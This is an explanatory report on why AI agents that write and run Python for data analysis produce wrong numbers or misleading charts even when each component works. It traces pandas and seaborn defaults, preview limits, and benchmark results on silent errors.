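# Composition failures in AI agents that run code and draw charts

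## How a language model works with an interpreter and a plotting library

A data-analysis agent is a program in which a large language model answers questions about data by writing code, usually in Python, that other software runs. The user uploads a spreadsheet and asks a question in ordinary language. The model writes a short program, a Python interpreter executes it, a plotting library draws a chart, and the model reports the result in prose. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat all offer this in some form. Some mistakes these agents make are obvious, such as code that crashes. But an agent can also produce a wrong number or a misleading chart even when the interpreter, the library and the model each work correctly. These are composition failures, which arise from what the parts pass, or fail to pass, to each other.

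A component is any part of the agent that takes an input and returns an output, such as a call to the model, the interpreter or the plotting library. The language model also acts as the orchestrator, deciding which tool to call, what input to give it and what to do with the result. A hand-off is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. The harness consists of the prompts, tool definitions, memory and control code that connect the model to everything else. Together, these parts form a compound AI system, which does a task with several interacting components instead of one model.

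### From the request to the code

Suppose a sales manager uploads a file of 40,000 orders, with columns for date, region, product and revenue, and types "plot revenue by region". The model usually works from a preview of the table. According to *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, ChatGPT reads the first several rows to learn the column names, data types and general shape of the data. In Le Chat, the model relies on the column headers, according to Mistral AI's *Analyze data*. In *KramaBench*, Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent, DS-Guru, that shows the model the whole table if it has fewer than N rows and the first N rows otherwise, where N depends on how much text the budget allows.

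At this hand-off, the model receives none of the data below the preview. If the file has "North" in its first rows and "north" from row 9,000 on, the preview doesn't show the second spelling, and a program that groups orders by region will produce two bars where the manager expects one. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fail Loudly* that only a complete list of a column's values, not a partial preview, can establish that some value is absent.

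From the preview, the model writes something like this:

```python
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
df = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
totals = df.groupby("region")["revenue"].sum()
print(totals)
plt.bar(totals.index, totals.values)
plt.savefig("revenue.png")
```

The interpreter receives only these seven lines. If the manager wanted figures net of refunds or for this year only but did not type that, the interpreter will apply those requirements only if the model wrote them into the code. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, a help page for users, says that ChatGPT may pick an analysis method or chart type that does not match the user's intent on the first try.

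### From the interpreter back to the model

The interpreter runs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that typically has no internet access. According to *Code execution tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, a run returns the printed output, any error text, a return code (0 for success) and identifiers for saved files. Variables stay in the sandbox, so after the seven lines above run, all 40,000 rows remain there in `df` and the model receives only a handful of printed totals.

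The model has even the totals only because of the `print` line. *DA-Code* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sorts the replies its harness sends to the model into five kinds: output from a successful command, an error message, an acknowledgement that the code ran without output, a rejection of a malformed or repeated action, and a notice that time ran out. A program that computed the totals and saved the chart without printing anything would get only the acknowledgement. The model could then describe the chart only by guessing or by running more code.

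Printing can also leave out data. The program above uses pandas, a Python library for tables. According to pandas' *Options and settings*, a table of more than 60 rows prints by default as 10 rows with a gap in the middle, and text in a cell is cut off at 50 characters. A table of four or five regions prints in full, but if the manager had asked for revenue by shop, with 300 shops, the model would receive only ten rows unless its code printed more. The chart would still show all 300 shops, so the chart and the paragraph under it would be based on different amounts of data.

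How long variables last depends on the product. ChatGPT runs its analyses in a notebook, which keeps variables between pieces of code. In OpenAI's tool for developers, a sandbox expires after 20 minutes without use, and every Python object in it is lost, according to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*. Claude's basic tool keeps files between runs but not variables; newer versions keep both if the developer also lets the sandboxed code call other tools. Anthropic says that when a developer gives Claude a second place to run code, Claude sometimes mixes up the two and acts as if they shared state.

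If the code crashes, the model receives the error text and can rewrite the program and try again. Gemini can make up to five such rewrites, according to Google's *Code execution* page, and DS-Guru makes five attempts by default. Retrying repairs crashes, but it helps much less when the code runs and answers the wrong question, because there is no error to prompt the model to check its work.

Lai and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much each kind of information helps. With OpenAI's o3 model, DS-Guru scored 9.64% on their tasks when it received only the names and paths of the files, 20.80% when it also received sample rows, and 22.08% when it also received errors to repair. The sample rows added about eleven points and the repair loop about one. Of the five other models, three gained at most 3.6 points from the repair loop and two did not gain. These models date from 2025 or earlier,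 so the scores are out of date, and a stronger model may well make better use of the feedback.

Huang and colleagues write the whole loop as three equations, which come out as follows in a shorter notation. The model $f$ chooses an action $a$ and some code $c$, the environment $g$ executes them and returns an observation $o$, and a function $h$ updates the memory $m$:

$$(a, c) = f(m, s)$$

$$(o, s') = g(a, c, s)$$

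$$m' = h(m \cup \{(a, c, o)\})$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the environment, and a prime marks the value after the step. The first equation gives the model that state directly, but in practice the model gets only the observations. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) makes the model's choice depend only on observation and memory, which is closer to what happens in the revenue example. The third equation does not show that Huang and colleagues' memory holds at most $k$ steps, beyond which the agent discards the oldest. In a long analysis, those are likely to be the steps in which the model first looked at the files.

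### From the plotting library to the user

The line `plt.bar` passes region names and heights to Matplotlib, the plotting library. Matplotlib draws each bar at the height the code supplies, measured from zero unless the code sets another baseline. If the same category name occurs twice, Matplotlib draws the bars on top of each other. If the model had skipped the grouping step and passed the raw columns, Matplotlib would have drawn 40,000 overlapping bars in a few positions, each position showing the largest single order in its region. This is documented behaviour, and the chart would have looked ordinary. Other libraries do more with the data before they draw. For example, one seaborn function first computes a statistic for each category, so the plotted height may not match any value in the file.

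The saved image then has to reach the user. Claude's tool gives each command an empty output directory and returns the files the command leaves there. Files saved elsewhere stay in the sandbox. The list of returned files goes to the developer's application and not to Claude, so Anthropic suggests having Claude list the directory in the same command as a check. The program above saves `revenue.png` to the working directory, so if it ran unchanged in Claude's sandbox, it would probably finish with return code 0 and the manager would get no chart. This should be uncommon, because the tool's built-in instructions tell Claude to copy files to the output directory. Google avoids the problem by returning Matplotlib graphs as images inside the response.

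The model may never look at the chart it draws, even though it often could. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can crop, zoom and rotate images with Python, and Gemini 3 Flash can zoom in on details too small to read. But unless the loop includes a step where the model opens the chart, its description is based on its own code and the printed totals. Neither would show overlapping labels or a bar that runs off the page.

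The model writes its answer last. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Code execution tool* shows a complete exchange about the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10. The program prints a standard deviation of 2.8722813232690143, and Claude reports "approximately 2.87". The program used a function that divides by the number of values, while the usual formula for a sample divides by one less and gives 3.03. The model made that choice when it wrote the code, but its answer doesn't mention it. The omission hardly matters for ten numbers, but a model can also choose a definition of revenue in its code and leave it out of the answer.

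### What each component guarantees

The interpreter has the strictest specification. It executes the code as written or returns an error. Its sandbox sets limits, such as 30 seconds of running time at Google or, by default, 1 GB of memory at OpenAI. The plotting library draws the values it receives according to its documented rules. Neither specification covers whether a column such as "revenue" is the right one to use.

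The model is the only component that has to work out what the manager wants, and it is also the only one without a guarantee. It has no formal specification. Its makers describe what it can do and ask users to check its work. OpenAI tells users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and UCCS warns of wrong calculations, misread column names and unsuitable statistical methods.

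The harness also affects the outcome, even when it is very thin. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) deliberately used a light wrapper that supplied a Python interpreter and left every decision to the model. Some models known for strong reasoning scored near zero with the standard prompt, and the researchers had to write a different one for them. By contrast, Yan and colleagues' RADAR harness makes the model declare the inputs of each operation and can reject an operation that conflicts with what earlier steps recorded about the data. Developers can change the prompts, tools and model separately or optimise them together.

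### Three benchmarks

Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on these agents. KramaBench has 104 questions from fields such as archaeology and wildfire prevention. To answer them, an agent must find, clean and combine the right files from collections totalling about 1,700. DA-Code has 500 tasks in a sandbox, from cleaning data to training machine-learning models and drawing charts. DABStep has 450 questions about payments, which the agent must answer from transaction data and written manuals.

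Of the three benchmarks, only DA-Code scores charts, in its 70 visualisation tasks. KramaBench and DABStep accept names, numbers and lists as answers, so their scores don't measure the plotting step.

### History

The idea of having a model alternate between reasoning in text and calling tools goes back to ReAct, a method published in 2023. Xu groups ReAct with MRKL, a design that routes parts of a task to specialised tools, and Toolformer, in which a model learns to use tools largely from examples it generates itself. Chat products took up the idea quickly. In November 2023, Georgia State University (2023) was already telling its teachers that ChatGPT Plus accepted uploaded files and ran Python to clean, merge and plot the data. The feature has been called Code Interpreter and Advanced Data Analysis. Early benchmark scores were low. The best model in Huang and colleagues' tests reached 30.5%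 on DA-Code in 2024, and the best in early 2025 reached 14.55% on DABStep's hard questions. By September 2026, RADAR had reached 47.1% on them.

### Use in 2026

Most users now work with these agents in a chat window and never write code. UCCS suggests them to researchers for survey results, to administrators for enrolment and budget figures, to faculty for grade distributions and to students for statistics assignments. OpenAI describes a workflow for businesses that starts by connecting to a company's data warehouse and ends with files to download. Developers build the same loop into their own products with tools that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell.

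ChatGPT shows the user the chart and the explanation first, with a link to the code at the end of the response. UCCS advises readers to open the code for important results and, for high-stakes decisions, to confirm the key findings with a second tool or method.

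## What counts as a composition failure

A composition failure occurs when an agent as a whole fails in a run where every component met its specification. Applying this definition requires writing down each component's specification. Engineers who build systems from separately designed parts do this with contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what a component assumes about its inputs and $G$ is what it guarantees about its outputs whenever $A$ holds. For pandas' grouping function, $A$ might be that the table has a column called `region`, and $G$ that the function returns one sum for each region named in that column.

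A component breaks its contract only when the contract's assumption holds and its guarantee doesn't. If the assumption is false, the component can return anything and still keep the contract, as *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) sets out formally. This is one way a run can go wrong with no component at fault.

Let $R$ be the requirement the user set. If every component satisfied its contract and $R$ is still false, one of two things happened.

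Some component's assumption may have been false. Take the earliest such component. Everything before it had its assumptions met and so delivered its guarantees, and those guarantees were too weak to make the next assumption true. Call this a mismatched hand-off. (If the false assumption concerns the user's own upload, say a corrupted file, the problem is the input and not the composition.)

Otherwise every assumption was true, so every guarantee was true as well, and the user still didn't get what they asked for. Call this an uncovered requirement:

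$$G_1 \land G_2 \land \dots \land G_n \not\Rightarrow R$$

More component testing can't fix an uncovered requirement. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the rule for combining component contracts. The combined contract is the strongest one that the system satisfies whenever each component satisfies its own. If $R$ doesn't follow from the combined contract, the system can fail to meet $R$ even if every component satisfies its contract.

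### The revenue example

Suppose the sales manager's file has only four orders:

| Region | Revenue |
|---|---|
| North | 100 |
| North | 300 |
| South | 200 |
| (blank) | 400 |

The manager types "plot total revenue by region and tell me how they compare". The model loads the file as `df` and writes:

```python
totals = df.groupby("region")["revenue"].sum()
totals.to_csv("totals.csv")
sns.barplot(df, x="region", y="revenue")
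plt.savefig("revenue.png")
```

According to the pandas reference, `groupby` drops rows whose group key is missing unless the code sets `dropna=False`. The saved table therefore shows 400 for North and 200 for South, a total of 600, while the file's total is 1,000.

The chart has a different problem, which is that the code passes seaborn the four order rows instead of the totals. `barplot` shows the mean by default, according to the seaborn reference. North's two orders average 200 and South's only order is 200, so the bars are equal. The model opens the chart and writes that the regions sell equally. North actually sold twice as much as South, and the answer leaves out 40% of the revenue.

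The sentence about equal sales comes from a mismatched hand-off between seaborn and the model. To read total sales from the bar heights, the model has to assume that the heights are totals, but seaborn's bar plot shows averages by default.

The missing 400 is an uncovered requirement. pandas returned the right sum for every named region, and no later step relied on the table covering all the orders. The manager did rely on the table being complete, but no component was designed to compare 600 with 1,000.

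Each error can be fixed with one argument. With `dropna=False`, the table gains a third row containing the 400, and with `estimator="sum"`, the bars for North and South show 400 and 200. Passing `totals` to `barplot` would also have given the right heights for the two regions, because the mean of a single number is that number. So `barplot` with the same defaults can be right or wrong depending on the data it receives. The one clue in the chart is a thin line from 100 to 300 through the top of North's bar, which is the 95% confidence interval seaborn adds by default. A plain chart of totals would have no such line.

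The loss is easy to spot with only four orders, but harder to spot in a larger dataset. *Pandas Groupby Warning*, a blog post about the same default, gives an example with $8 million of sales grouped by region and customer segment. Rows with no segment account for $981,000, so the default would drop about 12% of the sales from a table that otherwise looks complete.

### How much a hand-off can lose

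Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, directly measured how much hand-offs hurt performance, though with maths problems and no interpreter. They split each problem across several calls to one model. In one version, each call received only the previous call's output. In the other, it also received the original problem. Both versions used the same model, prompts and length limit.

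The open model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in the first version and 55.5% in the second. It solved 79.5% when a single call did everything. On a pipeline of four calls, 17 of 20 models lost a statistically clear amount of accuracy on MATH-500.

A large part of the loss can come from one instruction. In a shorter pipeline, Bu and colleagues had one call pass on a list of "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". Hiding the original problem then lowered gemma-3-12B's score by 36.5 points. When they told that call to also include "every relationship stated between them", the drop shrank to 7.0 points. This is an almost pure case of a mismatched hand-off, because the call that wrote the original list followed its prompt but left out the relationships the next call needed.

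They also checked that the missing information caused the loss. On another set of problems, they gave the later calls a copy of the problem with nearly every word blanked out, and this recovered nothing. On all seven models, showing the real problem only to the call after the lossy hand-off helped more than showing it only to the call before. The models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters. The largest current models may well write fuller notes to themselves, although the newer gemma-4-12B still lost 37.0 points.

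A requirement can go uncovered even when no component hands its output to another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists cases where separate models estimate the probabilities of related claims. In one, a Claude model gave one side of a question 0.84 and a Llama model gave the opposite side 0.89. Either number could be a plausible forecast on its own, but the two should add up to 1, not about 1.73. Both models still met their contracts if those only required a probability between 0 and 1.

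### Faulty components and unclear requests

If pandas had a bug and returned 500 for North, it would have broken its contract. The chart and the text would then show the manager the wrong number, even though every later component worked properly. This would be a component failure whose error spreads, and fixing pandas would fix it. It would also be a component failure if the model received a printed 400 and reported 4,000.

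An ambiguous request is a different case because it leaves $R$ unsettled. If the manager had typed only "compare the regions", the chart of average order value would be a fair answer. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who wants the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but leaves out the states and the means of transport and gets the flight time from Italy to France. They suggest that the agent either ask which cities and means of transport the user meant or state its assumptions in the answer.

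A composition failure can be hard to tell apart from an ambiguous request, because users leave some requirements unstated. Few managers would think to type "and include the orders with no region". A workable test is to imagine showing the user both versions. If they would call one wrong, and not just different from what they had in mind, the request implicitly included the requirement.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of models that search for documents before answering, uses the term more narrowly, to mean a wrong answer given even though the search found the right evidence. Under this report's definition, that would usually be a component failure, because the model is the component that is supposed to use the evidence.

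### Errors that only add up

An agent can also fail often with nothing wrong in how its parts fit together. Suppose it takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, all five succeed with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

or 77.4% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent, since a messy file can trip several of them at once. But there are limits that hold under any dependence. All five steps can't succeed more often than any one of them does, so the ceiling is 95%. For the floor, let $F_i$ be the event that step $i$ fails. The chance that at least one step fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

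$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_5) \le 5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$$

If each of an agent's five steps succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed in the same run at least 75% of the time. The rate is 75% if no two steps ever fail in the same run, and 95% if the steps always fail together.

Now suppose the agent succeeds in only 60% of runs. If the agent succeeds whenever all five steps do, the steps' failure rates inside the agent must add up to at least 40%, an average of at least 8% each, so at least one component succeeds less often inside the agent than the 95% measured in isolation. That doesn't prove a composition failure. The component may be getting inputs that violate its assumption, or inputs that are allowed but harder than the ones in its test. Components can also be entangled, so changing one affects how often another fails.

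The inference assumes that success requires only that every step succeed. If it also requires something else, such as a table that accounts for all the revenue, the agent can fall below 75% even with every step at 95%. An agent that notices and repairs failed steps can do better than 77.4%, or even 95%, so a good result doesn't rule out composition failures. Models don't always notice, though, and sometimes accept wrong tool results. The floor is useful only for short chains of reliable steps. With twenty steps at 95% it drops to zero, although independent steps would all succeed about 36% of the time. Because of sampling noise, an agent whose true rate is 75% could also easily score 70% over 100 runs.

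Some evidence suggests that agents do worse than the simple accumulation of errors would predict. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, says that long runs fail faster than a constant error rate would imply, and suggests that agents have trouble detecting and undoing early mistakes. *STaD* (2026) tested six models on three benchmarks and found that some seemed competent at every step in isolation but failed when they had to apply the same skills in context.

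*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved both intermediate steps of a maths problem in all eight attempts. When given both correct answers and asked for the full solution, it failed all eight times. The larger gpt-oss-20b solved the problem from the same material in six of eight attempts, so the material was sufficient. Whether this is a composition failure depends on whether some component's contract includes combining the steps, in which case Qwen3-8B failed at that job.

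Grading errors can inflate the count of composition failures. In the same work, 33–48% of the groups of problems, depending on the model, were first classed as "every step solved, whole problem failed". A review of the raw outputs then attributed 22–29% of those to grading errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program couldn't read. That left 24–37% of all groups, and some of those came from outlines with a missing step.

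### Whether the model is always to blame

A natural objection is that the revenue example is simply a mistake by the model. The model wrote the code, both defaults are in the documentation, and setting one argument would have fixed each error. A human analyst who sent the manager that chart would rightly get the blame.

This argument is hard to dispute for the chart. The manager asked for totals, but the code plotted means. If the model's contract requires the code to compute what the user asked for, the model broke that contract, and the chart is an ordinary model error.

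But that contract requires the model to deliver, on any data, what the user wants from the whole agent. If the interpreter and plotting library work, nearly every failure is then the model's by definition. That wouldn't help a developer decide whether to change the model, the preview, the plotting function or a check in the harness.

Knowledge of exactly what `dropna` does wouldn't always be enough either. If the first blank region lies below the preview, the model has no evidence that the setting matters for this file, and the same grouping code is correct for a file with no blanks. A careful model would look for missing regions or compare the totals with the file, but a developer could just as well put that check in the harness, where it would run every time.

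pandas could help too. tehunter (2025), in *ENH*, a feature request to the library's developers, asked for a warning whenever grouping drops missing keys, as several users had before. With such a warning, the loss would no longer be silent, and the agent could catch it without a better model.

We can hold the model responsible for the error because it was best placed to prevent it, and still think the error came from how the parts fit together. The contracts need to be written down before the run, because afterwards anyone can add a guarantee that would have prevented the failure and conclude that some component broke it.

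### Whether a model has a specification to keep

The opposite objection is that a language model has no specification, so it can't be said to have done what its specification requires. Stoica and colleagues make a distinction that strengthens this objection. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to check the result. For "solve $x^3 - x = 0$" the two coincide, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. A prompt in ordinary language often defines neither precisely. Stoica and colleagues ask how anyone can define the behaviour of a system built from several models without clearly understanding what each model should do.

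*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the program around the model has to supply the contract. The program can restrict when it calls the model, put constraints in the prompt and check the reply before acting on it. Since the model's behaviour varies, a guarantee about the reply holds only where the program checks it. For example, a prompt can tell the model to plot totals, not averages, but the program has to compare the bar heights with the grouped sums to make sure that it did.

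They looked for such contracts at 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. For each place, one AI agent worked out the necessary constraints from a description of the task, without access to the code. Another extracted the constraints that the code imposed, and human reviewers checked the work. The programs had some check both before and after the call at 82% of the places, but they failed to meet 63% of the necessary constraints, and only 5.3% of the places satisfied their whole contract. Of the constraints in prompts, 67% were requests that nothing enforced. These figures depend on the reconstructed contracts, which other reviewers might draw up more leniently, but the share of places that satisfy their whole contract could rise well above 5.3% and still be low.

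One of their examples shows how easily a hand-off can go wrong. STORM, a program that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." plus a reason. The code then checks only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the reply starts with a lowercase "no" or if the model refuses to answer.

The objection is largely right about the agents developers build now, but the definition still holds because an evaluator can write the missing contract. For a data-analysis agent, the contract might require that the code runs, that it uses only columns that exist, and that the text matches what the model saw. The revenue run meets all three requirements, since the bars were equal. Under a stricter contract, part of the same run becomes a model error. A composition failure rate therefore means little unless it is reported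 with the contracts used to measure it.

### How two fault taxonomies assign responsibility

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts failures by who or what was mainly responsible. A failure is agentic if it comes from avoidable behaviour by the agent, and non-agentic if it comes from outside conditions. It is mixed if both contribute materially, or if the evidence doesn't favour either. For example, a failed tool call is agentic if the agent invented a wrong argument, non-agentic if the request was valid but the service was unavailable, and mixed if the tool returned a malformed response and the agent didn't validate it.

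They applied these rules to 397 records from research papers and 1,196 episodes from GitHub, where programmers report and fix bugs:

| Responsibility | GitHub episodes | Literature records |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 618 (51.7%) | 271 (68.3%) |
| Non-agentic | 568 (47.5%) | 100 (25.2%) |
| Mixed | 10 (0.8%) | 26 (6.5%) |

The shares don't show that agent and tool interact in under 1% of failures. Li and colleagues warn that the shares don't estimate how common failures are in deployed agents, and the labels for the literature come partly from a language model. Their rules also favour a single main cause, with "mixed" as a last resort. Under those rules, the revenue run would probably count as agentic, because the model chose the arguments.

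"Mixed" doesn't mean the same as "composition failure". In the example of the malformed response, the tool most likely broke its own contract. Composition failures could be in any row of the table, and we can't tell from the published shares how many there are.

The classification is still useful for deciding where to look. The largest cluster on GitHub consists of 771 failures that occurred while the agent was carrying out actions such as tool calls. Of these, 61% were non-agentic and 39% were agentic, so the same visible symptom often had different sources.

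Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, asked where faults sit and what caused them, not who was responsible. They drew a sample of 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 projects and sorted them into 34 types. They place 155 faults in infrastructure, such as software dependencies and error handling, 86 in the agent's reasoning and control, 67 in context and memory, and 62 in the use of tools. (These add up to 370.)

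Their root causes are much closer to the idea of a mismatched hand-off. The most common is a data schema mismatch (101 cases, 28.0%), in which one component produces loosely structured data, another accepts only a strict format, and their developers made different assumptions about the data passed between them. The second is dependency drift (21.9%), in which an outside library changes and breaks assumptions built into the agent. Some of these cases surely involve plain bugs, but Shah and colleagues conclude that failures often originate at the boundaries between components.

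Both GitHub collections probably miss most failures like the revenue run, because people only report failures they notice. The most common symptoms in Shah and colleagues' sample are data and validation errors, crashes and unhandled exceptions. One of the 145 practitioners they surveyed about the taxonomy replied that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, rather than syntax errors, and suggested separating the two.

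## Code that runs but answers the wrong question

A silent error is a wrong result that an agent delivers without an exception, a warning or an admission of failure. Yan and colleagues audited 580 failed runs and found that 405 were silent. Many silent errors start where the model hands its code to the interpreter. The program finishes, but the model reports a number that answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked. The code responsible is usually ordinary, and most of the lines below would be right for a different file or question.

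### Wrong source or wrong filter

Suppose the sales manager asks for this year's revenue, and the file has both an order date and a shipping date. The model writes:

```python
this_year = df[df["ship_date"] >= "2026-01-01"]
```

A query that filters orders by delivery date instead of order date counts orders placed in December 2025 and received in January as January orders. Both columns contain dates, so the code runs without an error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a similar clinical case, in which an agent selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. In another of the paper's examples, the query includes trial accounts, but according to the model's explanation, they were left out. A user who reads only the explanation could not detect the mistake.

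*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 210 data tasks, describes an agent that missed almost a quarter of the relevant records. The agent had to select records by education requirement, but it filtered only on the column with that name and never searched the free-text job descriptions, where other records stated the requirement. It therefore analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Every later calculation could have been correct for those records and still have given the wrong answer to the question.

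Lei and colleagues class this as a planning failure. Across four models in December 2025, they put about 21% of failures in planning, 59% in execution and calculation, and 20% in interpretation. The execution category includes wrong calculations as well as crashes. In one case, the agent averaged unit prices within each sales channel when the task needed an average weighted by revenue, so the result was misleading about which channels were profitable.

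### Joins that multiply or drop rows

To break revenue down by customer type, the model has to combine the orders with a second table:

```python
merged = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
```

When merging tables, pandas by default keeps only the orders whose customer appears in both. If a customer appears twice in the second table, pandas repeats each of that customer's orders. A check on the row count can miss both effects. If five orders vanish and another five appear twice, the merged table has as many rows as the original.

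In an example from Lei and colleagues, an account has two rows that are both marked as the most recent, so the join counts its spending twice, as 20,000 instead of 10,000. The next step then calculates the company's total as 35,000 instead of 25,000 and the average per account as 17,500 instead of 12,500. pandas can turn this error into a crash, but only if the model includes `validate="many_to_one"` in the merge.

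A join can also lack a sensible key. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without a condition for pairing the rows.

### Wrong unit or data type

Some spreadsheets write large amounts with a comma, such as "1,200". pandas may then read the whole column as text, and the model may convert it like this:

```python
revenue = pd.to_numeric(df["revenue"], errors="coerce")
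```

With `errors="coerce"`, pandas replaces anything it can't convert with a missing value, and `sum` skips missing values, so every order of 1,000 or more disappears from the total. Without that argument the conversion would have crashed, so an agent trying to fix a crash could easily replace it with a silent error.

*RuleFlow* (2026), which uses language models to write rules for speeding up pandas code, found that some plain Python replacements matched pandas' output only when the data had no missing values.

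Units are harder to check because a number doesn't include its unit. An agent could reasonably report a rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% as one percentage point or as 25%. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, a November 2026 test in which agents wrote simulation models of factories, three of the 30 silent errors involved the unit of time.

### Deciding rows below the preview

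A filter written from the preview can miss a value:

```python
print(df.head())
kept = df[df["status"] != "cancelled"]
```

By default, `head` shows only the first five rows of a table. If the orders in those rows are all "complete" or "cancelled", a revenue filter that removes only cancelled orders looks right. But if "refunded" first appears in row 12,000, the program counts refunded orders as revenue. Printing `df["status"].unique()` would have listed all three values.

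### Stale variables in long sessions

Because a notebook keeps its variables, one request can corrupt the data for a later one. Suppose the manager asks what revenue would have been if prices were 10% lower:

```python
scenario = df
scenario["revenue"] *= 0.9
```

The first line gives the same table a second name instead of copying it, so the second line also changes `df`. The answer to the manager's question is correct. But if the manager asks for actual revenue twenty requests later, `df["revenue"].sum()` will be 10% too low, even though that line contains no mistake. RuleFlow had the same problem with rules that changed tables directly. Those rules were safe on their own but could go wrong when another notebook cell used the same data.

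*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sessions of this kind. Its 68 sessions contain 2,225 requests, about 33 per session, and are built from notebooks on Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and analyses. In one session about Netflix's markets, request 18 changes the film-length cutoff for that question only. Request 24 is for the scores as they stood at request 12, before the analysis included a penalty.

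In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models tested, answered 48.45% of requests correctly on average. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last. Later requests depend on more of the earlier ones, so the drop reflects both harder questions and accumulated errors.

The most common failures were cascades, in which the model handled the current request correctly but worked from a wrong earlier result. Cascades, choosing the wrong version of a table or definition, and failing to recall earlier information together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. Similarly, in DAComp's multi-stage database pipelines, about three-quarters of GPT-5's calculation errors in December 2025 came from a wrong result earlier in the pipeline.

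Xu and colleagues also tried clearing the notebook's variables once during each session. This slightly helped sessions that had been going badly and substantially hurt those that had been going well. They suggest that a reset removes useful variables as well as corrupted ones. That is plausible, but some of the pattern could be chance, because sessions picked for their low scores tend to do better when rerun, even if nothing is changed.

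### What a successful run rules out

An interpreter reports success when a program reaches its end without an unhandled exception. All five kinds of mistake let a program do that. Let $W$ mean that a program contains such a mistake, and $R$ that it runs without error. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(W \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(R \mid W)\,P(W) + P(R \mid \lnot W)\,P(\lnot W)}$$

If a program is equally likely to run with or without the mistake, then $P(R \mid W) = P(R \mid \lnot W)$, so $P(W \mid R) = P(W)$. A successful run is then no evidence of whether the mistake is there.

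In practice a few mistakes do stop a program. The factory study planted 45 defects in correct simulation models and checked whether each model still built and ran. Only four didn't, all because missing connections jammed the production line. If a third of an agent's models had defects like these 45 and every sound model ran, seeing a model run would lower the chance that it had a defect from 33% to 31%.

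*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that language models wrote to estimate causal effects. In September 2026, 426 of these programs ran without error, but 66 of them (15.5%) failed verification. Forty gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference, and 26 gave no estimate that could be extracted. The 50% margin is generous, and a 10% margin raises the failure rate to 27.2%.

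Models whose code ran more often also tended to be right more often, so the rate at which a model's code runs is some evidence of its accuracy. A single successful run is still only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### The Eurostat benchmark

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested two remedies, giving the model more information and letting it try again. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python to answer 30 questions, such as how far women's unemployment differs from men's, using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Each question named the dataset to use. Necula ran every question three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 runs, completed on 2 September 2026.

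In the task-only condition, the model received the question, the dataset's name and the required output format. In the metadata condition, it also received a card listing the dataset's codes and units. The other two conditions also allowed up to two retries if a safety check rejected the program, the program crashed or its output had the wrong format. A diagnosed retry showed the model what had gone wrong, while a blind retry repeated the original request without mentioning the failure.

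An answer counted as correct only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape of the result, values and unit were all right. The counts are out of 90 runs per condition:

| | Task only | Metadata | Diagnosed retry | Blind retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran | 71 | 69 | 90 | 87 |
| Correct answers | 25 | 46 | 69 | 69 |
| Silent errors | 46 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| of which wrong filters | 39 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
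| of which wrong shape | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| of which wrong unit | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| of which wrong values | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Among programs that ran, the share that gave a wrong answer (a silent error) fell from 46 of 71 (64.8%) with the task only to 23 of 69 (33.3%) with metadata, 21 of 90 (23.3%) with diagnosed retries and 18 of 87 (20.7%) with blind retries.

Metadata cut wrong filters from 39 to 4, probably because the card supplied codes that the model had otherwise been guessing. Wrong shapes and units rose from 6 to 17, but the metadata may not have caused any of these errors. Necula recorded each wrong answer only under its first error, so a program with both a wrong filter and a wrong unit counted as a wrong filter. If metadata fixed the filter, the same program would then count as a wrong unit.

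Explaining the failure to the model made almost no difference. Of the runs with a retry, 14 of 20 (70%) ended with a correct answer when the retry was diagnosed, and 10 of 15 (67%) when it was blind. Both conditions finished with 69 correct answers. The 95% interval for the difference between the conditions runs from −12.2 to 13.3 points, so a moderate advantage for either is still possible. The diagnoses covered crashes and formats but never the meaning of a result, and feedback that a total doesn't match the file might well do more.

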